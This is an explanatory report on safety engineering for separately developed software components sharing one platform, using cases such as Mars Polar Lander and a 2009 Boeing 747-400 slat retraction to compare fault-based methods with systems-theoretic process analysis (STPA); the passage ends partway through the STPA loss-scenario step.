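# Hazard analysis of emergent failures when separately developed AI components share one platform

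## What does it mean for a system to fail when none of its parts has failed?

In hazard analysis, safety engineers search a design for ways it could cause harm. Traditionally, they start from a breakdown, such as a stuck valve or a dead processor, and work out what follows. But some accidents happen when every part does what its developers specified and the combination is still dangerous. Engineers call such behaviour emergent because it belongs to the system as a whole and cannot be found by inspecting any single part. The problem matters more now that aircraft, vehicles and hospitals run software from several developers on shared computers. These programs depend on one another's data, and some are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

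The loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is a common example. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), describes what happened. Software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also normally gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The omission may have seemed harmless, since the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. However, the software engineers had chosen to start it early to even out the load on the processor. It therefore registered a landing while the craft was still 40 metres up, and cut the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the surface at 50 miles per hour (Thomas, *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*). The sensors worked and the software met its requirements,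 but a scheduling decision unrelated to landing meant the software was running when the false signal came.

### Faults, hazards and losses

A fault is a defect or breakdown that makes a component depart from its specification. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. A loss is damage to anything stakeholders value, above all life and health, but also property, a mission or confidential information. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The plant's engineers can't control those conditions, so they focus their analysis on the release, which they can control.

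Under these definitions, an aircraft leaving the runway is a hazard, and "brake failure" is one possible cause of it rather than a hazard itself. An analyst who includes a cause in the description of a hazard will tend to overlook the other causes. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, although flight can end in a loss, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

Faults and hazards can each occur without the other. A dead reading lamp in the cabin is a fault that endangers nobody. An emergent failure is a hazard without a fault, in which each component meets its specification but the system as a whole is unsafe.

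Several cases have involved thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown. Deploying them in the air would be dangerous, so software blocks them until signals such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed indicate that the aircraft has landed. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels skimmed over the water and the software did not receive those signals. The pilots could not deploy the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In Moscow in 2012, the reversers on a Tupolev airliner were blocked in the same way after a soft touchdown in a crosswind. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and quickly applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward until it struck a highway embankment. In both cases, the protective software worked as designed.

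A less serious example from the same handbook is closer to the case of separately developed components. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked, and neither organisation had any reason to study the other's equipment.

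Thomas, in work on deriving requirements from hazard analysis, calls these "component interaction accidents" and holds that they have become increasingly common. Fleming and Leveson, in *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics*, a 2014 paper on aircraft software, connect them to the systems theory principle that some properties have meaning only for a whole. An engineer can find an aircraft's weight by weighing its parts separately and adding up the results, but can't assess its safety this way, because safety depends on how the parts act on each other.

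Two other kinds of failure can look similar from outside. In a component breakdown, a part stops doing its job, as when a hydraulic line in the brakes bursts and the aircraft needs more runway to stop. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several parts. If the burst line also keeps the ground spoilers (wing panels that help slow a landed aircraft) from deploying, two functions are lost at once. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses this example to mark where its general safety rule begins to apply to brake systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has separate headings for single failures, common-cause failures and integrated systems.

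The Boeing 787 battery incidents of 2013 are hard to classify. The battery manufacturer had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system with valves to direct smoke out through cooling ducts. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move and the smoke could not be directed out. Leveson and Thomas list the case with Mars Polar Lander as a product of flawed system design, which is a reasonable view of the power supply. But a battery did malfunction, so the case does not meet the first condition for an emergent failure and belongs with common-cause failures.

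Perhaps nothing ever goes wrong without a fault. Somebody left a line out of the lander's requirements, and that omission looks like a defect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sets out a standard vocabulary in computer science, supports this view. It defines a fault as the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error, and an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to failure. It adds that a service can fail either by departing from its functional specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. In this broader sense, the missing requirement is itself a fault, and a failure without a fault is nearly a contradiction.

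The dispute is largely about words, but the narrower usage reflects a practical difference. The lander's software will pass a test against its requirements however often a developer runs it. Finding the defect requires comparing those requirements with the behaviour of the legs and with the processor schedule, and in a large project perhaps no single developer knows all three. An emergent failure has causes, often obvious in hindsight, but every component would pass a test against its own specification.

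### From one computer per function to a shared platform

Aircraft designers long gave each function its own computer. Rushby (1999) describes this federated architecture in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study for NASA and the FAA. The autopilot, flight management system and cockpit displays each run on a separate computer system and interact only by exchanging data. Because they share so little, a fault in one computer or program is unlikely to spread to the others.

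This arrangement requires a lot of hardware. According to Rushby, the major functions of a large airliner use up to 50 processors, partly because safety requires copies: typically four or more for primary flight control and displays, three for the autopilot, and two for flight management. The manufacturer and the airline must buy, house, power, cool and maintain all of them. Even with these copies, one faulty processor in any function may be enough to keep the aircraft on the ground.

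Integrated modular avionics replaces the separate computers with a shared platform, where several components use the same processors, memory, operating system and data network. Fleming and Leveson say this reduces weight, power consumption and maintenance, and considerably reduces wiring, but they give no figures. Rushby adds that a pool of interchangeable processors can tolerate a breakdown, so an airline can delay the repair until the aircraft reaches a major maintenance base.

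Another attraction is independent development. Different groups within a manufacturer, or different companies, can each write an application to a common programming interface, and an integrator can combine them. The aircraft manufacturer can later upgrade an application or add a new one. But Rushby (2001) pointed out in *Modular Certification* that regulators certified aircraft as a whole and had no established basis for certifying a software component apart from the particular aircraft that would carry it.

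Federated aircraft also had interaction problems. Engine thrust and pitch angle affect each other in flight, yet the autothrottle managed thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, with no higher function to coordinate them. Rushby quotes an account in which the two systems constantly upset each other, most of all in turbulence or wind shear, to the point where ride quality became unacceptable. The systems shared no computer, but were coupled through the aircraft itself. Rushby attributes this division of control to historical accident, blames it for much of the confusing behaviour that pilots met in automated cockpits, and regards integration as the best hope of a more rational arrangement.

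Fleming and Leveson, by contrast, stress a risk of replacing the old wiring with a data network. The wiring was cumbersome, but it limited how many functions could come to depend on one another, since every dependence needed a cable. A data network removes that limit. The two positions are compatible, because a shared platform makes it easier to coordinate functions on purpose and also easier for unexamined dependences to accumulate.

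### Isolation and exchange

Partitioning is one of two engineering measures that let separately developed software run side by side. It gives each component its own memory and processor time, so that one cannot corrupt or starve another. Rushby distinguishes spatial partitioning, which protects each component's code, private data and devices, from temporal partitioning, which protects its access to the processor and other shared resources. The spacecraft Phobos I was lost after a spatial failure, in which a keyboard buffer overflowed into memory that belonged to a critical flight-control function. As a benchmark, Rushby proposes an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor and dedicated lines to the others. A partitioned system should contain faults as well as this imaginary one would. The benchmark includes the lines because partitioned components still have to exchange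 data.

The interface control document is the agreed description of the data that components pass to each other. For software, it typically covers format, coding, timing and update rate, the definition of each data element, the order of messages and the procedure for handling errors. A company can build its component to this description without seeing any other company's source code. The document omits, by design, the logic that produces the values, and this affects safety.

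Components remain coupled after partitioning. In data coupling, one component depends on information that another produces. For example, an aircraft's ground proximity warning system and flight management system both need its altitude, though they use it for very different purposes. In control coupling, one component influences another's execution, as when one program's output determines whether a second program runs. Fleming and Leveson regard data dependence as necessary and desirable in avionics, since aircraft functions need information from each other to work. Designers can reduce coupling, but a platform whose components had none would be of little use.

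### Where components share platforms now

Road vehicles are the clearest current case with learned components. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) surveys how vehicle computing has changed. Carmakers used to add a function by adding an electronic control unit, a small dedicated computer, and the most advanced cars may have over 100. Manufacturers first grouped these units under domain controllers for functions such as the powertrain or driver assistance. More recent designs group control by physical zone of the vehicle or concentrate it in a powerful central computer. The survey describes automated driving as a pipeline of detection, positioning, mapping, motion planning and vehicle control, and reviews the artificial intelligence techniques used at every stage. Planning depends on the output of detection, which is data coupling between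 components that may both be learned. Manufacturers can also send new software to cars already on the road, so the components in use a year after sale may differ from those engineers examined beforehand.

Shared platforms are well established in avionics, and the FAA's 2024 guidance specifically addresses integrated systems. The applications Fleming and Leveson analysed, including flap control and thrust reversal, are conventional software. A learned component on such a platform would run in a partition and exchange data like the other applications, but an analysis devised for software with written rules might not work as well on it.

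Hospital record systems also combine software and rules from several sources. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines clinical decision support at the United States Department of Veterans Affairs, where automatic alerts, reminders and order sets run on a commercial record system. Three or four people manage the catalogue of thousands of rules. The vendor supplies some of them as "model rules", and the department is in some instances several versions behind the vendor's latest release. These are written rules, not learned models, so the case illustrates a shared platform and divided responsibility but does not include a learned component.

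Citing a 2016 survey, Thomas and colleagues report that most deficiencies in decision support are found by chance, often during patient care (83%) and less often in a routine test (31%; the two figures overlap). These deficiencies include ordinary defects as well as harmful interactions, so the figures do not measure how common emergent failures are, but they are a reason to look for problems earlier.

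The question is whether an analysis made before operation can find emergent failures. Such an analysis has no broken part to start from, and the analysts may have to work across several companies. STPA is built for this task. It attributes accidents to inadequate control and does not presuppose a fault. Fleming and Leveson extended it to applications that share data, but their extension concerns conventional software. We need separate evidence on whether it can also find failures among learned components.

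## Why do isolation, interface documents and fault-based analysis miss these failures?

Aircraft manufacturers already have safeguards for separately developed components. The integrator partitions the shared platform, the suppliers agree on interface control documents, and safety engineers work out how each component could break down and what would follow. This analysis depends on the first two safeguards, because engineers can study components one at a time only if the components have no important interactions, or if the engineers already know what those interactions are.

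Fleming and Leveson identify two assumptions behind the use of isolation and interface documents. The first is that partitioning, together with some form of interface control, isolates the aircraft's functions from each other. The second is that interface control gives engineers a thorough understanding of any remaining interactions. They consider partitioning and interface control valuable and necessary, but argue that the assumptions fail when components depend heavily on each other's data or influence each other's execution, as is normal in avionics.

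### What partitioning leaves open

Partitioning protects memory and processor time, but it does not prevent a message that arrives on schedule and in the right format from leading the receiver to do the wrong thing.

*Integrated Modular Avionics Approval Concerns* (Bartley, 2008), presented by FAA staff at a conference on airborne software, lists "erroneous assumptions regarding robust partitioning" among the regulator's worries. In Bartley's simplified example, a shared resource on the left-hand platform fails and corrupts a value that function A produces. Function B can no longer compare the left-hand and right-hand values, so it marks its own output invalid. Part of function C needs that output and stops, and the crew receives an alert about function C, two steps away from the fault, even though every partition has held.

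According to Bartley, such cascades are older than modular avionics, but they are much harder to analyse now because modern systems exchange so much data. Somebody also has to test the partitions together, the functions together, and the whole platform in the aircraft. When several companies each supply a piece, they can easily overlook this work, especially when the schedule slips.

Bartley's example begins with a breakdown, and an engineer who traced the fault far enough would reach function C. In the next example, the failure can occur without a breakdown.

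### One signal, four meanings

In an example that Fleming and Leveson take from Bartley and Lingberg, the component that controls an aircraft's flaps sends a "flaps extended" signal to other components. Flaps are panels that extend from a wing to give more lift at low speed. The signal occupies two bits of a data word: 01 means extended, 10 means not extended, 00 means invalid and 11 is unused. An interface document with this list lets another company read the bits, including the code for a known fault. But it does not define the physical meaning of "extended", for which there are at least four possibilities.

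The flaps and the pilot's lever both have detents, mechanical stops that hold them at set positions. "Up" is the retracted position, and "1" is the first extended position.

| "Flaps extended" is true when | Two seconds after the pilot moves the lever from up to 1 | Lever at 1, but a hydraulic failure has left the flaps up |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right flaps are both at detent 1 or beyond | False | False |
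| Neither the left nor the right flap is at the up detent | True | False |
| The lever is at detent 1 or beyond | True | True |
| The lever is not at the up detent | True | True |

The flaps leave the up position almost immediately but can take 5 to 10 seconds to reach detent 1. During that time, the first definition gives a different result from the others. If the hydraulics fail, both lever definitions indicate that the flaps are extended when they are not.

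No single definition suits every receiver. A crew taking off needs the flaps fully out before relying on their lift, so a signal that turns true when they start to move comes too early. A component controlling the thrust reversers needs a signal that shows whether a flap is in the path of the exhaust, so one that turns true only at detent 1 comes too late. The flap controller and the reverser controller could both meet their specifications while the reversers blew exhaust onto a moving flap.

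The signal's meaning can also change after everyone has agreed on it. Suppose the flap supplier finds a problem late in development and solves it by computing "flaps extended" from the lever instead of from the flaps themselves. The bits, format and update rate stay the same, and so does the interface document. Under one proposed rule for modular avionics, a change needs a change impact analysis only if it requires revising that document. The flap supplier would therefore conclude that the change could not affect any other component, and the companies that use the signal would not hear about it.

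Fleming and Leveson reject the assumption behind this rule. They quote Bartley and Lingberg's conclusion that the designers of the receiving system have to judge the effect, because the flap specialists do not know what other companies do with the signal.

The rule is appealing because it could reduce the cost of certification. Nicholson, Conmy and colleagues warn in *Generating and Maintaining a Safety Argument for Integrated Modular Systems* that certification will be prohibitively expensive unless engineers can update the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, piece by piece as the system changes. A quick test for which changes matter would save a lot of work, but an unchanged interface document is a poor test because the behaviour behind it can still change.

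The flaps document was arguably just badly written. Interface documents normally define each data element, and a proper definition would say whether "extended" refers to the flaps or the lever, and to which detent. Moving the logic to the lever would then force a revision. Better definitions are a good answer to the example as it stands, and probably the easiest improvement to make.

However, the timing entries in an interface control document usually cover how often a component sends a value, not how long after a physical event the value changes. A document that covered all such behaviour would have to describe the supplier's internal logic. Fleming and Leveson say it would then no longer be an interface control document, and the supplier would lose some of the independence that made separate development attractive. Even a perfect definition of the signal would not show the flap supplier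 how the reverser component uses it.

Some organisations instead use an "interface definition document", which the supplier alone controls. Fleming and Leveson think this makes matters worse. It does seem to exclude the users of the data, the people who could notice that a definition does not fit its use.

### The Boeing 747-400 at Johannesburg

A serious incident in 2009 shows what can happen when one function acts on another's data in a situation its designers did not consider. On 11 May, a Boeing 747-400 carrying 283 people was taking off from Johannesburg for London. Just before the pilots raised the nose, a group of flaps on the leading edge of the wings retracted automatically.

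The retraction was by design. On every 747, these flaps retract when the pilots move the reverse thrust handle, because exhaust from the reversers would otherwise hit the panels and wear them out sooner. The 747-400, certified in 1989, added a second trigger. Its flap control unit also retracted the flaps if the aircraft was on the ground and the unit received signals that both inboard or both outboard reversers had left their stowed position.

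The South African Civil Aviation Authority reported in *Boeing B747-400, G-BYGA, Group 'A' Leading edge slats retracted on take-off roll* (2010) that the sequence took less than a minute. At 125.6 knots, the flap control unit received a signal that the reverser on engine 3 was out of position. At 150 knots, the aircraft passed the decision speed, after which a crew is normally committed to taking off. At 159.9 knots, the same signal came from engine 2. The unit now had signals from both inboard engines, and at 167.3 knots it began to retract the flaps. The aircraft left the ground at about 176 knots with much less lift than the pilots expected, and the stall warning started when it was 4 feet up.

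The first officer, who had aerobatic experience, kept the aircraft in the air while the captain called out the height. Once the aircraft registered that it was off the ground, the flap control unit extended the flaps again. They were fully out about 23 seconds after they had begun to retract. The crew dumped fuel and landed safely, still not knowing what had happened. The only cockpit sign of the retraction was a change of colour on the flap display, which the investigators considered hardly visible.

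The trigger was a spurious signal. The investigators found no evidence that either reverser had deployed, but their report is inconsistent about the locks. According to its summary, one of the four locking gearboxes on each engine had unlocked, but according to its findings, the reversers did not unlock. The airline's engineers found that the reversers had been sitting towards the rear of their acceptable range at high engine power, and that the position sensors on three engines, including engines 2 and 3, were outside the limits in the maintenance manual. Part of the reverser system was therefore out of specification, so the incident is a case of bad data spreading from one function to another rather than a pure example of a hazard without a fault.

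The flap control unit had no fault. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 747-400 and -400F Series Airplanes* (2009), which made a repair compulsory, states that the unit "performed as designed". The unit's logic checked whether the aircraft was on the ground, which is true during take-off as well as after landing. That gap existed whatever caused the two signals. The South African investigators concluded that nobody had identified the possibility when the retraction logic was amended.

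Flaps had also retracted in an earlier incident, when objects left near the cockpit's lower screen touched a reverse thrust lever as the throttles moved forward. The crew abandoned the take-off. In 1997, Boeing told operators to modify the switches in the thrust levers to prevent accidental retraction, and the FAA later made the change mandatory. The Johannesburg aircraft had the modification, but its flap control unit could still retract the flaps during take-off if the command came from another source.

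The FAA also reports that one operator had seen 12 reverser indications, false or genuine, during take-offs over three years, each from a single engine. Each one therefore met half of the condition for retraction, and seven led crews to reject the take-off. Johannesburg was the first known case with two engines at once.

Boeing's repair rerouted one wire per engine so that the flap control unit no longer received the reverser position signals. The flaps would still retract when a pilot lifted the reverse handle. The repair removed a data dependence that had protected the panels from wear but had also created a new hazard.

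Removing a connection can make a system less safe. The stall warning system also used flap position, and when the flaps retracted, it lowered the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) at which it would warn. The pilots received a timely warning because of that connection.

The 747-400 was not an integrated modular design, and Fleming and Leveson acknowledge that such interactions happened on decades-old aircraft. They expect shared platforms to increase the number of potential interactions, perhaps by orders of magnitude. They base this prediction on the removal of physical wiring and offer no count to support it.

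### What a fault-based analysis would record

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst works up from the parts, listing each component, the ways it could fail to perform its designed function within specified limits, and the effect of each failure on the system. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down through its causes, which are joined by AND gates where all are necessary and OR gates where any one is enough. The lowest-level causes usually include breakdowns and human errors, whose probabilities the analyst can combine.

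*Integrating Safety Analysis Techniques, Supporting Identification of Common Cause Failures* (Mauri, 2000) describes the common task in complex designs as finding how failures start at low levels and how combinations of them spread upwards. Both methods suit this task well but offer little when no low-level failure exists.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries, starts from intended behaviour. A team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" or "late" to each flow in the design and discusses the possible causes and consequences of each deviation. Engineers have adapted the method to software, where typical guidewords are omission, commission (something happens that should not), early, late and value. Pumfrey (1999) included one such adaptation in the thesis *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, and already observed there that the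 limits of existing analysis techniques were becoming obvious.

For the flaps signal, and the danger that reverser exhaust strikes an extended flap, the three methods could produce rows like these:

| Method | Entry | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Flap controller keeps sending "not extended" after the flaps have moved out | Broken position sensor | Reverser operates with a flap in the exhaust |
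| Fault tree | Reverser on AND flap out AND signal reads "not extended" | Broken sensor OR corrupted data word | Exhaust strikes the flap |
| HAZOP, guideword "late" | "Extended" arrives after the flaps are already out | Slow sensor OR network delay | Reverser operates before the signal changes |

These rows are useful because they might lead engineers to add a second sensor or a check on the data word. But they cover only signals that are wrong or late by the flap supplier's standard, and leave out a signal that is correct and on time but that the reverser component interprets differently.

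An FMEA has no natural place for that row because no component has failed. A fault tree has the right event at the top, and the analyst can add a branch for mismatched definitions, but only if they already suspect a mismatch. The rules for building the tree do not lead the analyst to that branch.

HAZOP comes closest, because the word "late" makes the team decide when a signal is due. A signal that turns true at detent 1 is on time by the supplier's definition, but 5 to 10 seconds late if the team asks when the reverser component needs to know that a flap is moving. The team might well add this row if an engineer who understands the reversers attends the meeting. Fleming and Leveson treat HAZOP as another form of failure analysis and say that attempts to apply it to software have not succeeded. That seems too harsh for this example, because the method can prompt the right question, although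 whether it does depends on who attends and which definition of normal they use.

The change from flap position to lever position also creates a problem that a new FMEA of the hydraulics should find. If the hydraulics fail, the flaps stay up while the signal now reads "extended". But under the rule about unchanged interface documents, only the flap supplier would have a reason to do this analysis. That supplier could record the cause but would have to guess the consequence, which depends on other companies' components.

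### What the defenders of these methods can reply

Safety engineers have known for a long time that parts can fail together, and they have methods for it. In a common-cause analysis, they check whether events that a fault tree treats as independent share a power supply, a location, a maintenance procedure or a piece of software. The 747 shows why this matters. Its retraction logic required two reverser signals, which is an AND gate. If *p* is the chance of a false signal from one engine during a take-off, and the engines are independent, the chance of false signals from a given pair is

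*P* = *p* × *p*.

If *p* is one in 10,000, an invented value, the chance of a double signal is one in 100 million. But if a tenth of false signals come from a cause that affects both engines at once, the chance is about one in 100,000, a thousand times higher.

The problems in the two engines at Johannesburg had plausible shared causes. Both engines were at high power, and both had sensors outside the manual's limits. The airline's engineers also noted low air pressure from the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies the aircraft on the ground. This air can be used to stow the reversers. The engineers thought the low pressure could conceivably have left both reversers not fully stowed, but they did not prove it. A common-cause analysis that included these conditions could have cast doubt on the AND gate before the incident.

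Car manufacturers use a related method, dependent-failure analysis, which covers common causes and cascades in which one element's failure makes another fail. It would be a reasonable way to look for failures like Bartley's three-function example. Fleming and Leveson quote a critique of aviation guidance that calls for more attention to common-mode, common-cause and cascading effects on modular platforms. One can read this as a request to extend fault-based analysis, which would not require a different theory of accidents.

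Conmy and McDermid (2001), in *High Level Failure Analysis for Integrated Modular Avionics*, also applied guidewords to modular avionics. They analysed a computing platform separately from the applications it would carry. They described the platform's services to applications as six high-level functions and used guidewords to generate deviations from each. They found a number of design weaknesses that needed further work. This kind of analysis can cover communication and scheduling, where the same problem could affect several components.

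Fleming and Leveson object that Conmy and McDermid consider only failures, and so would miss a hazard that arises when every function behaves normally, as in the flaps case. They are right about the flaps, because a message delivered on time with an ambiguous meaning is not a deviation in the platform's service, as a late message would be. A study of the platform without its applications would be unlikely to find the ambiguity, since the platform carries the bits without interpreting their physical meaning.

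In older practice, aerospace engineers do ask whether software could cause a hazardous condition while working as specified. Where specifications are informal, they answer with skill and judgement. But they lack a systematic way to search for such cases across many components, which Fleming and Leveson's extension of STPA is meant to provide.

A later proposal from the same group of researchers comes closer to addressing the problem. In *Safety Assurance Contracts for Integrated Modular Avionics*, Conmy, Nicholson and McDermid analyse each component in the context of the whole design and derive safety requirements for it. They then write a contract between that component and any component that relies on it. The contract records what the user relies on, what the provider guarantees, and therefore what behaviour a change must preserve.

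A contract for the flaps signal could require it to turn true as soon as either flap leaves the up position. The flap supplier could not then base the signal on lever position without breaking the contract, even if the signal's format stayed the same. The contract therefore protects against such a change better than an ordinary interface document does, but whoever writes it must still realise that the reverser component relies on the moment a flap leaves the up position, not on the arrival at detent 1.

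### How well engineers know the dependencies

All of these replies assume that engineers know which functions depend on which. *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Vogelsang and Fuhrmann, 2013) tests this assumption on the driver assistance and driving dynamics software of a future BMW sports utility vehicle. The software had 94 features, meaning functions that a driver or another outside system would perceive. A network of 325 smaller building blocks implemented them, and one block could serve several features.

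The researchers recorded a dependency whenever a building block of one feature sent data to a building block of another. They found 1,451 dependencies, carried by 234 different signals. They report that at least 85% of the features depended on one another, but only nine of the 94 had no dependencies, so about 90% had at least one. One feature received data from 48 others, and one influenced 53, more than half of the system.

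The count could be too high, because a data channel between two features does not prove that one changes the other's behaviour in a way that matters. It could also be too low. The researchers left out features connected only through a shared building block, because they did not know the blocks' internal behaviour, and they could not see connections through the physical world, such as two controllers that both affect the car's motion. An earlier study by Vogelsang and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a truck, where at least 69% of 55 features were connected.

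To find out what developers knew, the researchers interviewed four BMW experts, each responsible for 12 to 46 features, and showed them a sample of dependencies from their own areas. The experts had not known about 58% of them. They found sensible explanations for most of these once they looked at the signals involved. They could not explain 11% of the whole sample, so some of the supposed dependencies may have been artefacts of the analysis. Even among the dependencies they found plausible, the experts had been unaware of just over half.

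Four people at one company are a small basis for a general percentage, and the paper gives the sample as 89 dependencies in the text but 100 in the table of results. But the result is more striking because the software was at a final stage of development and had already passed several architectural reviews and tests. All of it was also in a single company's database, from which a simple program extracted the dependencies in about three seconds. An integrator who combines components from several companies may have no such database, and its engineers could easily know less than BMW's did.

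The study counted dependencies, not hazards, and most of the 1,451 were presumably harmless. Analysts would still have to check each one, because the flaps case shows that the same signal can be safe for one receiver and dangerous for another. Applying five guidewords to each of the 234 signals gives 1,170 questions, while applying them to each dependency gives 7,255. Analysts could answer many of these quickly, but only for the dependencies they knew about.

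The experts Vogelsang and Fuhrmann interviewed gave two main reasons for the gaps in their knowledge of dependencies. Many dependencies came from architectural decisions, such as having one central building block provide a signal that many features used. The documentation was also incomplete. One remark was that developers do not explicitly document dependencies between features they know work together correctly.

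## How does systems-theoretic process analysis work?

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, not from a broken part. They then look for commands that could lead to those losses, and for reasons a person or software might give such a command.

### Safety as control

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the accident model behind STPA. Leveson treats safety as a control problem, whereas older models describe an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. In STAMP, an accident happens when a system's design and operation do not adequately enforce the limits on its behaviour that Leveson calls safety constraints. For Mars Polar Lander, the constraint was that the craft must not hit the surface with more than a certain force. A broken part can still contribute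 to an accident, but the analyst also has to explain why nothing in the design, maintenance or supervision made up for it.

Controls here include fences, inspection schedules and government regulations. Leveson distinguishes passive controls, which protect by their presence, from active controls, which have to detect a condition and respond to it. One of her examples is a door that covers a high-power electrical outlet. If the circuit runs through the door, opening the door cuts the power. If designers use software instead, a sensor has to detect the open door, a controller has to interpret the signal, and a switch has to cut the power before anyone reaches inside. Software makes the design more flexible, but it also makes safety depend on information as well as physical parts.

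An active control works as a loop. A controller (a person or software) sends commands to a process and receives feedback about the result. Its commands depend on its control algorithm (its rules or procedures) and its process model (its assumptions about the process). A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current temperature and the target. If somebody puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the sensor correctly measures warm air, the heating stays off, and the room is cold even though every part works.

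Leveson argues that a mismatch between the process model and the process can usually explain accidents in which components interact badly. Such a mismatch can also make a breakdown worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a faulty valve did not move as the operators had commanded, but their instruments indicated that it had. The indicator worked as designed, but it showed whether the valve had electrical power, not its position.

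STAMP can describe almost any accident as inadequate control. Leveson and Thomas consider this breadth an advantage, because the model covers chains of failures as well as other causes. But it also means that describing an accident this way does little to confirm the model. For an engineer, the test is whether STPA, the procedure based on STAMP, leads analysts to causes they would otherwise miss.

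### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. In her 2011 book, Leveson numbers only the last two and treats the first two as preparation. In the first step, analysts agree with stakeholders on the losses to prevent, then identify the hazards that could lead to them.

The main example in the handbook is the wheel brakes of an airliner. The losses include injury or death and damage to the aircraft. One of the hazards, H-4, is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Preventing this requires control of deceleration, acceleration and steering, so the analysts can divide H-4 into narrower hazards, including these:

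- **H-4.1:** The aircraft slows down too little after landing, during a rejected take-off or while taxiing.
- **H-4.3:** The aircraft slows down after passing its decision speed on take-off.
- **H-4.6:** The aircraft accelerates too little during take-off.

Analysts reverse a hazard to get a safety constraint. For example, H-4.1 becomes the constraint that the aircraft must start to slow within a certain time of landing and slow at a certain rate. Leveson and Thomas don't specify the time or rate because analysts can do this step before a design exists.

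None of these hazards is defined in terms of the brakes, so the analysts can then consider reverse thrust, a wet runway or a badly chosen software rule.

### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw the system as a hierarchy of control loops. In the wheel-brake diagram, the flight crew is at the top, the brake system control unit is in the middle, and the physical brakes are at the bottom. Downward arrows represent commands, and upward arrows represent feedback. The control unit includes a controller called Autobrake, which applies the brakes automatically after a landing or a rejected take-off. The crew can arm or disarm Autobrake, switch off the whole unit, or brake with the pedals.

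The analysts use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. Autobrake has to brake after landing, so its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed. Switches that detect weight on the wheels could supply this. Autobrake also has to pulse the brakes when the wheels skid, so its process model must include whether the wheels are skidding. It could get this from wheel speeds and the inertial reference unit, which measures the aircraft's motion independently of the wheels.

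The diagram shows functions, not physical wiring. An arrow means the design will provide a way to send a command or information, but the message may not arrive and the receiver may not act on it. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that can give a command but receives no feedback showing when the command is safe.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard: the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. The table has one example of each for the Brake command.

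| Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobrake | Does not provide | Brake command | During the landing roll, when the crew has armed Autobrake | H-4.1 |
| Autobrake | Provides | Brake command | During a normal take-off | H-4.3, H-4.6 |
| Autobrake | Provides too late | Brake command | After touchdown | H-4.1 |
| Autobrake | Stops too soon | Brake command | During the landing roll, before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | H-4.1 |

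Each row is a complete unsafe control action. The top row, written as a sentence, is "Autobrake does not provide the Brake command during the landing roll when the crew has armed it, so the aircraft may slow down too little (H-4.1)."

The context is essential because no command is unsafe in every situation. Engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were always unsafe. In a longer version of the table, Leveson and Thomas list as unsafe both braking before the wheels have left the runway on a normal take-off and not braking after take-off, since the wheels should stop turning before they retract.

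The context of an unsafe control action has to describe the actual state of the aircraft, such as "during a normal take-off". "When Autobrake wrongly registers a landing" is incorrect because it gives one possible cause and could distract the analyst from others. The analysts also keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists. For example, the crew could brake with the pedals if Autobrake did nothing, but they might react too late.

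Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. This is plausible for a single command, which is either absent or present and, if present, can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. Conflicts between commands from several controllers need a separate analysis. Even with a complete set of types, an analyst can miss unsafe control actions by failing to think of the contexts in which they occur. Leveson mentions a procedure by Thomas for going through every combination of relevant conditions. With four phases of movement on the ground, Autobrake armed or disarmed, and a wet or dry runway, one command would have 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 contexts to check. That is manageable, but the procedure can't cover conditions that nobody listed.

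Analysts can also reverse each unsafe control action to get a requirement, such as "Autobrake must provide the Brake command during the landing roll when the crew has armed it." Programmers can work from this, but it does not ensure that Autobrake will detect a landing roll when one begins. Leveson makes a similar point about a chemical reactor whose software must open a cooling-water valve before a catalyst valve. Even if the software sent both commands in the right order, the reactor could still overheat if the water valve jammed and nothing measured the flow.

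### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts look for causes by identifying loss scenarios, which explain how a controller could give an unsafe command or how a safe command could be carried out badly. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives analysts unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Controller incorrectly believes X because …".

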